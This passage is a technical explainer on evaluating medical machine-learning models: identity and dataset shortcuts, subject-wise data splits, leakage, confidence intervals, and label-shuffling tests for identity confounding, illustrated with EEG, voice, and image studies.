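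Liu and He also tested whether the network was just memorising images by randomly splitting a single collection into three and training a network to tell the parts apart. It did no better than guessing on new images, so the 84.7% accuracy must reflect real differences between the collections. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, found that networks could still recognise the source from the outlines of objects or from written descriptions of the images. The collections differ in what they depict as well as in file format and camera, so converting all files to the same format would not make them indistinguishable.

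The source dataset of an EEG recording is also readable. In *Exploiting Multiple EEG Data Domains with Adversarial Learning*, Bethge, Hallgarten and colleagues (2022) combined four public emotion datasets. Their training method reduced the information about the source dataset in the network's embeddings by 35%, but much of it remained.

### What a recogniser's score permits one to conclude

A high score shows that a network can extract the identity from the records, but a model trained on the diagnosis may not use it. A low score is weaker evidence, because a larger network or more data might succeed where this recogniser failed. One way to judge the recogniser's sensitivity is to add an artificial trace of known strength to some records and see whether it is detected. Pavlak and colleagues did this with 36 combinations of artefact and correlation with the label, and their test detected 32.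 The four misses all involved very mild image compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic models (their AUROC changed by less than 0.001 on average).

A network can use identity as a shortcut even if it doesn't always recognise the person. Suppose it identifies the right person for 62.6% of records from 40 people, half of them patients, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other 39. Of those 39, 19 have the same diagnosis as the right person, so mistaking the person for one of them still gives the correct diagnosis. The network would get the diagnosis right for 62.6 + 37.4 × 19/39 ≈ 81% of the records.

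When the identity and the label each have two equally common values, the accuracy of predicting the label from the identity can be calculated from how readable the identity is and how strongly it correlates with the label. In the 75/25 example, if a network identifies the device correctly in 90% of records and its errors are unrelated to the diagnosis, predicting the diagnosis from the device succeeds 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time, compared with 75% if it always identified the device correctly.

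### The Johns Hopkins auditing tool

G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, automates these two measurements. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, call them *utility* and *detectability*. An attribute's utility is its mutual information with the label, adjusted for the number of categories and for chance. It can be calculated from the metadata alone, without training a model.

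They measure detectability as the mutual information between an attribute's true values and a network's predictions of them from the records. They divide the data into several parts and train a network on all but one, repeating this until every record has a prediction from a network that did not train on it. When the disease affects the record, as it does in an image, they train separate networks for each label, so that signs of the disease cannot help to predict the attribute. When the record comes before the label, as in predicting deaths from measurements, they train on all labels together, because separating them would make an attribute look detectable when it is not. Among people who died, for example, two unrelated causes of death become correlated, because someone who did not have one is more likely to have had the other.

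On a public collection of 25,331 skin images with labels for malignancy, the scores were as follows.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original dimensions rank highest, and are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The researchers resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels before training, but the network could still detect the original size. Skin colour was fairly detectable but had no utility in this dataset.

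A utility of 0.05 is larger than it looks. For a balanced two-valued attribute, it would correspond to a φ of about 0.26, which means the attribute alone would predict the label correctly 63% of the time. To express the danger as a drop in AUROC, Drenkow and colleagues inserted an artificial mark that any network can detect and varied how often it agreed with the label. They trained a diagnostic model at each level of agreement and tested it on images in which every mark indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark had the same utility as the top attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly an upper limit, since real attributes are harder to detect and their link to the diagnosis seldom reverses completely in a new clinic.

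Some evidence suggests that the ranking predicts harm. In earlier experiments by Pavlak and colleagues, artefacts with higher utility were associated with larger drops in AUROC, and among artefacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones did more harm. However, these artefacts were simple and artificial.

The ranking does not distinguish shortcuts from legitimate signs of disease. In data from 34,386 intensive-care records, the most detectable attributes included missing temperature readings and ventilator use. A missing reading may reflect a hospital's routine, while ventilator use usually means the patient is seriously ill. A clinician therefore has to judge which attributes a model may use.

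Automated tools also produce false alarms. Three of the methods in *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for finding shortcuts in embeddings, reported shortcuts in artificial data that had none. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but it would have missed the weakest real effect, which only five methods detected.

G-AUDIT can only rank recorded attributes, and it scores them one at a time. Suppose hospital A examined its patients on device 1 and its controls on device 2, while hospital B did the opposite, with equal numbers in all four groups. Hospital and device would each have a utility of zero, yet together they determine the diagnosis. An auditor can catch this by entering the combination of hospital and device as a single attribute.

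## Splitting the data by person

A subject-wise split keeps the people in the test set out of the training data, but doing the steps in the wrong order can easily spoil it.

### Assign people before anything else

A safe order is:

1. Give each person one identifier that is unique across the whole dataset.
2. Assign the identifiers to a training set, a validation set (on which developers choose settings and decide when to stop training) and a test set, with a similar share of patients in each.
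3. Cut the recordings into segments.
4. Calculate normalisation constants and select features on the training people only, and augment only their records.
5. Check that no identifier appears in more than one set.

The identifier for each person may be hard to find. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, had to extract it from the names of recordings in a public voice dataset. In the data behind *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features*, folders for different diagnoses reused the same participant numbers, so the researchers combined folder and number into a single key. Grouping by number alone would have treated two people as one, but would still have kept both on the same side of the split. Giving one person two identifiers is worse, because that person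 can end up in both the training and test sets. This can happen when someone returns for a second visit or appears in two collections that are pooled.

Segmenting recordings before splitting the data is risky because segments often overlap. If five-second segments start every 1.25 seconds, neighbours share 75% of their signal, and a random split will put overlapping segments in both the training and test sets. *Deep learning approaches for EEG-based healthcare applications*, a review, lists this and normalising the whole dataset before splitting it as common forms of *data leakage*, in which information about the test data reaches the model during development.

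Selecting features before splitting the data can greatly inflate a model's score, even without repeated records. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used blood samples from 59 people, one per person, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity in each. The AUROC was 0.998 when they chose the measurements that best separated patients from controls in the whole group before splitting the data, but 0.711 when they chose them within each training set. With that many measurements, about 1,100 would differ between the groups at the 5% level by chance alone, and using the test people's labels in the selection favours measurements whose chance differences also hold in the test set. Selecting by variance, which ignores the labels, did not inflate the score.

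The validation people must also be new to the model, as Kamrud, Borghetti and Schubert Kabban (2021) point out in *The Effects of Individual Differences, Non-Stationarity, and the Importance of Data Partitioning*. Otherwise, developers will tend to keep whichever version of the network is best at recognising the training people, and the test score, though still accurate, will measure a badly chosen model.

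### Four ways to hold people out

With a *fixed hold-out*, developers set some people aside once. In *grouped k-fold cross-validation*, they divide the people into k groups and train k models, testing each on the group left out of its training. *Leave-one-person-out* is the extreme case, with one person per group. *Nested cross-validation* also splits each training set, and developers use these inner splits to choose settings.

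The table shows what each would involve for 72 people. The nested version leaves out one person at a time in the outer loop, splits the remaining people into three groups in the inner loop, and tries ten settings.

| Scheme | People for training and tuning | People per test | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hold-out of 20% | 58 | 14 | 1 |
| Grouped 5-fold | 57 or 58 | 14 or 15 | 5 |
| Leave-one-person-out | 71 | 1 | 72 |
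| Nested | 71 | 1 | 2,232 |

A fixed hold-out takes little compute, and developers can set aside the test people's data from the start. This matters because repeatedly testing ideas on the same people gradually fits the model to them. Saeb's team, in their exchange with Little and Varoquaux, call this reuse the most important problem with subject-wise testing. The weakness of a hold-out is that, with few people, the score depends heavily on who is in the test set.

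Leave-one-person-out cross-validation trains each model on everyone except one person, which helps when data are scarce, but leaves only that person for testing. An AUROC needs both patients and controls, so it cannot be calculated for one person with a fixed label. Researchers therefore pool the predictions from all the models and calculate a single AUROC. Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher who reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, objects to pooling because each test result is then no longer independent of the training sets.

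Leaving out one person at a time and pooling the predictions can distort the AUROC. With 10 patients and 10 controls, a useless model that ignores the record and returns the share of patients in its training set gives each left-out patient a score of 9/19 (0.47) and each left-out control 10/19 (0.53). Every patient therefore scores lower than every control, and the pooled AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. Datta and Miranda Soberanis still pool predictions because one of their datasets has only eight controls, but they leave out larger groups with a similar mix of patients and controls, which reduces the distortion.

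Varoquaux recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data, with many repeats. In practice, this means repeating grouped k-fold with a new assignment of people to folds each time. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that shuffling the rows before calling scikit-learn's GroupKFold function does not produce a new assignment, so ten "repeats" may be the same split ten times. They instead used a related function, StratifiedGroupKFold, with its own shuffling switched on.

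Whether larger held-out groups are better is disputed. *The AHEPA EEG benchmark*, a review of studies on a public dementia dataset, marks down a paper for using grouped 5-fold, arguing that it is weaker than leave-one-person-out and inflates performance on small datasets. Inflation seems unlikely, since each model trains on fewer people than under leave-one-person-out. The best comparison is *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger, 2026), which used 623 sideways hops by 72 people who had had knee surgery and trained ten kinds of classifier to tell who was afraid of another injury. The accuracies under grouped 3-fold and leave-one-person-out never differed by more than 0.04, and grouped 3-fold gave the higher figure for only two of the ten classifiers.

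Nested cross-validation prevents settings from being chosen by their test scores, but it takes more computing time. It also fails if the inner splits are record-wise, because settings that help the model recognise people then score higher. The chosen settings may differ between outer rounds, so the resulting score measures the model-building procedure rather than any single model. Nested cross-validation remains rare. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, found it in 7% of studies.

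In the hop data, nesting changed the accuracy by at most 0.02. However, the runs without nesting used fixed settings, so they had no tuning to inflate their scores, and the small difference doesn't show that nesting is unnecessary. Karbalaie and colleagues also ranked the features once, on pooled data, before any of the splits. They argue that this keeps the comparison fair, but if the ranking used the labels of people who were later tested, all of their accuracies are somewhat too high.

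### The number of people sets the uncertainty

The same hop data can show how wide a confidence interval should be. One of the classifiers, called extra trees, combines many randomised decision trees. Under leave-one-person-out, it labelled an average of 67% of a person's hops correctly, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points between people. The standard error is 0.34/√72 = 0.040, so the 95% interval is

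0.67 ± 1.96 × 0.040, or 0.59 to 0.75.

If we wrongly treat the 623 hops as independent, the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33/623) = 0.019, and the interval runs from 0.63 to 0.71. This interval is less than half as wide. It is too narrow because the classifier tends to get most of a person's hops right or most of them wrong.

With N records in total and m per person, the number of independent records that would carry the same information is about

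N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the model's successes on two records of the same person. Here m is about 8.7, and the two standard errors imply a ρ of about 0.46. The 623 hops are therefore worth about 138 independent ones. If everyone had hopped thousands of times, the figure would have levelled off at 72/0.46, or about 156, and the margin of error would have fallen only from 0.079 to 0.074. Doubling the number of people would bring it down to 0.056.

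For an AUROC, which has no such simple formula, researchers can use a bootstrap over people. They draw people at random with replacement, recalculate the score from all the records of the people drawn, and repeat this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the scores. Repeating the cross-validation with new splits reduces some of the chance variation from how people are assigned, but it doesn't increase the number of people. Datta and Miranda Soberanis warn that scores from repeated splits depend on each other because the training sets overlap, and that tests which ignore this overstate certainty. The interval of 0.59 to 0.75 is slightly too narrow for the same reason.

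### What record-wise splits do to a score

Several groups have trained the same model under both kinds of split. Brookshire and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, reused two published networks unchanged, one for Alzheimer's disease and one for epileptic seizures. Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi (2021), in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques*, classified smartphone recordings of people saying "aaah". Saeb and colleagues used phone sensors to recognise six activities, including sitting and climbing stairs.

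| Task | People | Accuracy, record-wise | Accuracy, subject-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease from EEG (Brookshire and colleagues) | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Seizures from EEG (Brookshire and colleagues) | 14 | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Fear of injury from hops, extra trees (Karbalaie and colleagues) | 72 | 91% | 66% |
| Parkinson's disease from voice (Tougui and colleagues) | about 2,460 | 74% | 62–63% |
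| Activity from phone sensors (Saeb and colleagues) | 30 | 98% | 93% |

The Alzheimer's network did no better than guessing on new people (the 95% interval was 43.1% to 64.8%). The comparison group had memory complaints but no measurable impairment, and was ten years younger on average. This age difference could have helped the network tell the groups apart even in new people, but apparently it did not.

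The seizure result needs a different explanation, because the label varies within each person. The data had only 47 seizures, which the researchers cut into 1.5-second segments, so the record-wise split put segments of the same seizure in both the training and test sets. The network may have recognised individual seizures or learned what a seizure looks like in each patient, and either would help less with a new patient.

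Each person in the voice data contributed only two recordings, so one other recording of the same speaker in the training set was enough to raise the average accuracy by about 11 points. Tougui and colleagues also set aside a third of the speakers entirely. For one of their two classifiers, the record-wise estimate differed from the accuracy on these speakers by more than 25 points, and the subject-wise estimate by about 3.

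A record-wise split can also change which model looks best. In the hop data, extra trees and a nearest-neighbour classifier both scored 0.91 with this split, while logistic regression scored 0.70. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels a hop by finding the most similar hops in the training data, which will often be by the same person. Under leave-one-person-out, it was still first, but all ten classifiers scored between 0.62 and 0.69.

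The largest gap in the published stress results is harder to interpret. In *From Theory to Application*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted LaBraM, an EEG foundation model, to detect elevated stress in graduate students. They reported a balanced accuracy of 90.47%, the best of four random splits. The others gave 87.05%, 87.01% and 66.84%. They kept each recording in one set, but each student had several recordings, so the same student could be in both the training and test sets. The test set usually contained only two recordings with elevated stress. Since balanced accuracy gives each class half the weight, misclassifying one of them would lower the score by 25 percentage points.

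Lin and colleagues tested LaBraM and two other foundation models on the same dataset, with no person in both the training and test sets, and got 0.43 to 0.50. The best of their other models, a small network trained from scratch, reached 0.545. They also used 70 recordings instead of the other study's 82 and scored whole recordings instead of five-second segments, so shared students may explain only part of the gap of 40 points or more. Still, none of the models showed a convincing ability to detect stress in someone new.

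Wang, Zhang and colleagues considered leaving out one student at a time but decided it would take too much computing time. They reported that a training run took about two hours, so leaving out each of the 18 students in turn would have taken about 36 hours, and grouped 5-fold cross-validation about ten.

The same fault occurs with images. Researchers often cut three-dimensional brain scans into two-dimensional slices, and neighbouring slices show nearly the same anatomy. If slices from one scan fall on both sides of a split, the network is tested on images almost identical to some it was trained on. Brookshire and colleagues cite reviews that documented leakage between training and test sets in studies of magnetic resonance imaging and of optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image cross-sections of tissue. The leakage strongly inflated test accuracy in the OCT studies.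 Microscope images carry the same risk, because one blood sample yields many pictures of cells with the same staining. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) describes a leukaemia dataset on which entries to the original competition had modest scores, while later studies that split by image reported nearly perfect ones. Patients shared between the training and test sets may explain part of the difference.

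### How common the fault still is

Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors and found that 28 (45%) used record-wise splits. The median error was 5.6% in the record-wise papers and 13% in the subject-wise ones, although the papers also differed in task and data. Both groups received about the same number of citations.

The problem was worse in EEG research. Kamrud and colleagues cite a review in which only 23 of 108 models meant to work across people had been tested on new people. Brookshire and colleagues found that only 17 of 63 deep-learning papers on brain disorders had clearly split their data by person. They counted a paper as record-wise if it described segmenting the recordings but did not mention splitting by person, so some of the other 46 may have split by person without saying so.

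More recent reviews suggest that progress has been slow:

- *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* screened 95 papers, drawn from reviews published between 2023 and 2025. It found leakage through the split in 41 and through feature selection in 34, with 14 papers in both groups. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without.
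- *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* found that 13 of 28 studies (46%) did not address the possibility of shared participants.
- *The AHEPA EEG benchmark* found papers from 2025 that still appeared to split by segment.

In heart research, the main problem seems to be poor reporting. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* notes that several major studies split their data by patient, including work on detecting a weak left ventricle and high blood potassium. Others report only a split by date, by recording or by "dataset". A split by date can put the same person in both the training and test sets if they had ECGs in both periods.

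### The case for record-wise splits

The best-known defence of record-wise splits is by Max Little, who also reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues. Little assumes that each person's records form a cluster and that every record is an independent draw from the mixture of clusters. A random split then gives the training and test sets the same distribution, as standard cross-validation theory requires, whereas a subject-wise split puts each cluster entirely in one set, so the distributions differ. Little's example was a feature from a study that tracked Parkinson's disease through the voice. Each person's distribution of the feature differed from everyone else's, yet successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated. On this view, a model may do poorly on new people because it underfits (learns too little of the pattern), not because it relies on an identity shortcut.

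Saeb's team reply that in a small group, a record-wise split would let us diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length. Varoquaux accepts that models may underfit, but argues that the intended use should decide how to split the data. If the model will be used on new people, the evaluation should estimate its average error over people it has not seen.

The dispute comes down to where future records will come from. In Little's mixture, they come from the same clusters, and so the same people, as the training data. A record-wise test is right in that case, because the model that had memorised twenty people would label their next records correctly. In diagnosis, each new patient is a new cluster, so a record-wise test is wrong even if the records within a cluster are independent of each other.

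Little's point about underfitting still holds despite this reply, but it doesn't make the subject-wise score wrong. The clinic's next patient will be missing from the training data too, so the model will do just as badly on that patient. The score can, however, understate how well the same method would work if trained on more people. In the activity data of Saeb and colleagues, the subject-wise error was 27% when the model trained on one person and about 7% when it trained on 29, while the record-wise error stayed at about 2%. Plotting the subject-wise score against the number of people in the training data can therefore show whether recruiting more should help, which is the case if the curve is still rising.

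Datta and Miranda Soberanis have since tested both splits by predicting symptom severity from the voice data behind Little's example, which contain 5,875 recordings of 42 people. R² (the share of the variation in severity that the model explains) was 0.105 with a record-wise split and −0.037 with a subject-wise split, which is worse than always predicting the average. A more flexible model did not close the gap, so the model's simplicity is probably not the cause. But 42 people may be too few, as Little would expect.

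Little also suggests running both record-wise and subject-wise splits, treating an unexpected gap as a sign of confounding, and then fixing the confounding at its source. That advice is sound as long as nobody reports the record-wise score as the accuracy for new patients. Changing the split only changes the measurement, and traces of the hospital or recording session in the data can still raise a subject-wise score.

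### Matching the split to the use

The title of Saeb and colleagues' paper gives the general rule, which is to approximate the use-case. The test data should relate to the training data in the same way as the data the model will be used on.

| The model will be used on | The test set should contain |
|---|---|
| New people at the same hospitals | All records of some people |
| New hospitals | All records from some hospitals |
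| People it was trained on | Their later records |
| New people, after a calibration period | People left out of training, scored only after their calibration records |

Testing a model on the people it was trained on is legitimate when it will serve only them. Kamrud and colleagues give the example of a brain–computer interface, which lets someone control a device through brain activity, built for a fixed group of users. They ask that such studies state this limit so that nobody assumes the accuracy holds for the general population. The same applies to a seizure detector tuned to one patient, although Brookshire and colleagues point out that each new patient would first need a large set of labelled recordings.

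If a model will be used on people already in its training data, each person's earlier records should go into the training set and their later ones into the test set. A random split is wrong here too, because it lets the model use Thursday's records to predict Wednesday's state. Where segments overlap or change slowly, a gap between the two periods keeps near-copies from appearing in both sets. This test makes sense only if the label varies over time or describes a future event, because the developers already know a fixed diagnosis for everyone in the training data.

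The score also needs a suitable baseline, since many states change little from one day to the next. In *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*, Allgaier and Pryss (2024) analysed seven datasets from health apps in which users repeatedly answered questionnaires. In one, the task was to predict how distressing a user's tinnitus would be at the next questionnaire, typically 11 hours later. Across the datasets, they found that repeating the user's last answer was a reasonable prediction and could outperform a machine-learning model. A model for known users should therefore have to beat that rule, which needs no training.

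## Measuring how much of a score comes from recognising people

A record-wise score can exceed a subject-wise one because the model may be recognising people or because, as Little argued, it may have had too few people to learn the disease from. Chaibub Neto and colleagues devised a permutation test to distinguish these explanations. They train the model on labels unrelated to the disease, so a score far above chance has to come from recognising people.

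### Shuffling diagnoses between people

The test has five steps:

1. Split the records at random into a training and a test set, and keep this split throughout.
2. Train the model on the true diagnoses and note its test score.
3. Shuffle the diagnoses between people. Each person gets one diagnosis, which applies to all their records in both sets.
4. Train a new model on the shuffled diagnoses, and score it against the shuffled diagnoses of the test records.
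5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for instance 1,000.

After step 3, a healthy person may be labelled as a patient in all of their records. Signs of the disease no longer help predict the label, but a model that recognises the person can still return the label they had in training. The shuffling has to be done by person, because shuffling single records would also break the link between person and label, and any model's score would drop to chance.

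If the shuffled scores centre well above an AUROC of 0.5, the model can do well by recognising people. Comparing them with the true score then shows whether the model has learned anything about the disease as well. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, calculates the p-value for this comparison as

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of shuffles and k the number of them that score at least as high as the true labels. The added 1 stands for the true labelling, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. Without it, p could come out as exactly zero. With 19 shuffles, p cannot go below 0.05, and with 999 it cannot go below 0.001.

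### Eight people and 70 relabellings

With 4 patients and 4 controls, there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to assign the diagnoses, so we can try them all. Because the true labelling is one of the 70, p can't be lower than 1/70, or about 0.014.

Of two idealised models, one recognises every person but cannot detect the disease at all, while the other detects the disease perfectly but cannot tell one patient from another or one control from another.

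| Patients who keep their label | Relabellings | AUROC, recognises people | AUROC, detects the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 or 1 | 32 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 36 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Both models score 1.0 on the true labels. The model that recognises people also scores 1.0 on every other labelling, so its p-value is 70/70, or 1. The model that detects the disease scores 1.0 on only one other labelling, the one with every label swapped, because it then learns the same rule with the two labels exchanged. Its p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. Most models learn the swapped rule equally well, so in practice their p-values cannot be as low as 1/70.

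The last column also shows that a shuffled score can exceed 0.5 even when the model recognises no one. The scores in that column average 0.63 over the 70 relabellings, because the shuffled labels often agree or disagree with the true ones by chance. Their median is 0.5. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the test, uses the median to measure identity confounding. It still reports a median of 0.55 in simulated data from 20 people who differed only in whether they had the disease. A small excess over 0.5 in a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model recognises people.

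### Voices and finger taps

The researchers applied the test mainly to data from mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease recorded themselves on their phones doing tasks such as holding a vowel or tapping the screen. The smallest comparison used 11 male patients and 11 male controls, each with at least 100 recordings. They paired each patient with a control of the same age and, where possible, similar education.

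On the voice recordings, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) reached an AUROC of 0.952 with a record-wise split. With shuffled diagnoses, the median AUROC was 0.954, so the true score was no better than a typical shuffled one (p = 0.58). None of 30 different record-wise splits gave a p-value below 0.05. With a subject-wise split, the classifier also failed to detect the disease (p = 0.72).

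Luck in the labelling cannot explain a median of 0.954. For 11 patients and 11 controls, the average for the disease-detecting model in the table would be 0.59. Nor can luck in the scoring. If a model's outputs have nothing to do with the labels, and there are no ties, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

√((n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>0</sub> + 1) / (12 n<sub>1</sub> n<sub>0</sub>))

where n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of test records with each label. Half the recordings were in the test set, so there were at least 550 of each, and the standard deviation is at most 0.017. The median is 26 standard deviations above 0.5. Chaibub Neto and colleagues offer this calculation as a shortcut. Their full test for identity confounding also scrambles the features between records, and it required training 300,000 models.

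For tapping, the shuffled scores were again far above 0.5, though a little lower than for voice. Unlike with voice, the true score was in their upper tail (p = 0.014), so the classifier learned something about Parkinson's disease from the taps as well as recognising who was tapping. With a subject-wise split, the evidence was weaker (p = 0.055) and varied a lot with the choice of test people, as expected with 22 of them.

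Chaibub Neto and colleagues then added more people, up to 240 for voice and 290 for tapping. The shuffled scores fell but stayed above 0.5. The researchers attribute the fall to the difficulty of telling more people apart, which is plausible. However, to find more people they had to lower the minimum number of recordings per person, first to 50 and then to 10. The models therefore also had less data on each person, and the results do not show which change mattered more.

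These results mostly answer Little's objection for the voice data. A model trained on shuffled diagnoses has no disease pattern to underfit, yet it still scored 0.95. The researchers also simulated data under Little's own assumption that records are clustered but otherwise independent. With no disease effect in the data, the AUROC was 0.89 with a record-wise split and 0.43 with a subject-wise split. They accept that some underfitting probably occurred in the tapping data, but it cannot explain the whole gap.

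### Able to recognise people, or relying on it

Subtracting the shuffled score from the true one does not give the disease's share of the score. With shuffled labels, the model can learn only signatures, but with the true labels it may learn the disease instead. In another of the simulations, the data contained both a disease effect and personal signatures. The record-wise AUROC was 0.97 and the shuffled scores were above 0.5, so subtraction would have attributed part of the 0.97 to recognition. Yet the same kind of model reached 0.95 on new people, where recognition could not help.

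The test can also miss a real disease signal when recognition alone gives an almost perfect score, because the disease cannot then raise the score further. A p-value of 0.5 in such a case does not mean that the signal contains no trace of the disease. The subject-wise score is needed to check for one, so it makes sense to report it next to the shuffled score.

### The same test with deep networks

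Retraining a model a thousand times is much quicker for a random forest than for a large network. If one training run takes two hours, 1,000 shuffles take 83 days. Wang and colleagues therefore used a much smaller version of the test in 2024. They gave each person a random label, trained networks with a record-wise split, and compared the F1 scores with those for the true labels. One of the networks was Medformer, a transformer for medical signals. The three datasets were ADFTD (the dementia dataset with 88 people) and two collections of ECGs.

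| Dataset | F1, true labels | F1, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| ADFTD | 97.56 | 97.12 |
| PTB | 99.90 | 99.69 |
| PTB-XL | 88.02 | 71.15 |

On the two smaller datasets, random labels lowered the network's score by less than half a point. On PTB-XL, which has far more people, the score fell by 17 points, in line with the trend in mPower. But the resulting 71.15 is still higher than the 59.97 that Medformer reached on PTB-XL with true labels and a subject-wise split, so it was better at reproducing random labels for people in its training data than at diagnosing new people. The 17-point drop is hard to interpret further because the researchers drew new labels instead of shuffling the existing ones. That changed how common each class was, which by itself affects F1.

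Their 2026 revision corrects this by shuffling. It uses a different network and the EEG dataset of 50 people, which has both a label that is fixed for each person (Parkinson's disease) and one that varies (type of sound).

| Label | Split | F1, true labels | F1, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | Record-wise | 98.35 | 98.15 |
| Parkinson's disease | Subject-wise | 67.69 | 49.60 |
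| Type of sound | Record-wise | 65.25 | 49.77 |
| Type of sound | Subject-wise | 64.35 | 48.92 |

The same network also identified which of the 50 people a record came from, with an F1 of 98.59. The revision concludes from the record-wise results on Parkinson's disease that a high score of this kind is meaningless, since the model may have learned little or nothing about the disease. The "may" is warranted, because the revision's network did better than guessing on new people in ADFTD, where Medformer had scored almost as well with random labels as with real ones. Its AUROC there was 0.67, which is still poor.

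For the sounds, the fall to about 50 is weak evidence that identity cannot be a shortcut when the label varies, although Wang and colleagues take it as confirmation. For this task, they shuffled the labels of single records across the whole dataset, which gave every person roughly the same mix of labels. Knowing the person would then be useless even if it had been useful before. The small gap between the two splits with true labels is much better evidence.

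Chaibub Neto and colleagues say their test does not apply directly when people have more than one label, and suggest that restricted permutations might extend it. One option would be to shuffle each person's labels among that person's own records. Each person's most common label would stay the same, so any score above chance would show how much a model gains from recognising people.

### Shuffling with a subject-wise split

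With a subject-wise split, the same shuffling measures the effect of chance. The test people are new, so the shuffled scores centre on 0.5, and their spread shows how high a score can get by luck with so few people. Alve tried this on two public datasets. Wrist-movement data from 55 people, 23 of them with depression, gave an AUROC of 0.928. None of 201 shuffles reached it, so p = 1/202, or 0.005. Phone data from 38 students, seven of whom had high depression scores, gave an AUROC of 0.636. Nine of 57 shuffles did at least as well, so p = 10/58, or 0.17.

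The p-value is correct only if each shuffle repeats every step that uses the labels, including the choice between models. In Alve's simulations with 40 people and no real effect, picking the best of eight models and then shuffling the labels for that model alone gave a false positive 24% of the time. Repeating the whole search in each shuffle reduced this to 4%. These figures are rough because each comes from at most 30 simulated datasets, but the direction is as expected.

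A low p-value does not show which property of the people the model has detected. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, used embeddings from five EEG foundation models to tell a Korean dataset from a Western one. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five and about 0.5 with shuffled labels. This rules out chance, but the difference between the datasets could lie in the equipment, the processing or the patients.

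### Baselines that see only the metadata

Age, sex and hospital cause the same problem in studies of diagnosis. If the patients are older than the controls, age predicts the true diagnosis. Shuffling the labels between people breaks both this link and the link to the disease. A model that detects age will therefore do better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, and it will look as if it has learned to detect the disease. Matching by age in mPower was meant to prevent this.

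Shuffling labels only among people from the same hospital or age group is a partial remedy, which Alve recommends where these groups are known. The hospital then predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicts the true ones, so its contribution appears in both scores. But if a hospital has only patients and no controls, shuffling within it leaves every label unchanged.

A simpler check is to train a small model on the metadata alone, with people split into training and test sets as they were for the network, and compare the two scores. Sifat and colleagues did this in their gait study, using the site name as the metadata.

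Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, compared a voice model with a logistic regression that used only age. They took recordings of 106 people with Parkinson's disease and 147 controls from Bridge2AI Voice, a public collection from five clinical sites in the United States and Canada. The patients were 72 years old on average and the controls 45. The voice model, a network with 86 million parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.843 with the data split by person, and the logistic regression reached 0.875.

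The difference between 0.843 and 0.875 is within the margin of error, so age alone did about as well as the network. This does not prove that the network used age. Averaging its predictions with those of a model based on age and sex gave 0.924, so the network had picked up something other than age and sex. To test whether this was the disease, the researchers looked at the 129 people aged 60 to 80, among whom patients and controls differed in age by only 1.4 years on average. In this group, age alone scored 0.568 and the network scored 0.787. A new network trained only on this age group scored 0.798.

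Every Canadian in the comparison was a patient. In the group aged 60 to 80, 45 of the 84 patients were Canadian and none of the 45 controls were. A rule that calls all Canadians ill and everyone else healthy would have an AUROC of (45/84 + 1)/2 = 0.77, nearly as high as the network's. In the full group, country alone would have given an AUROC of 0.79. A network could infer the country from accents, microphones or rooms, and retraining on the same age group does not prevent this. The study's baseline included age and sex but not country.

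Shukla and colleagues give most weight to the 84 Americans aged 60 to 80, for whom the AUROC was 0.726. Among 28 pairs of these Americans, matched by age and sex, it was 0.760 (95% interval 0.628 to 0.877), while age alone was at chance. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the test participants' scores to decide when to stop training. The voice still seems to carry some sign of Parkinson's disease, though much less than the score of 0.843 implied. The researchers could not make a similar estimate for dementia, where age scored 0.905 and the network 0.895, because only two of the Americans aged 60 to 80 had dementia.

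The list of recordings each person has can itself reveal the diagnosis. When the researchers let the network use all eight speech tasks, its AUROC rose to 0.942. They suspect that the pattern of completed and missing tasks reflected age and illness. A metadata baseline should therefore also include which records each person has, and how many.

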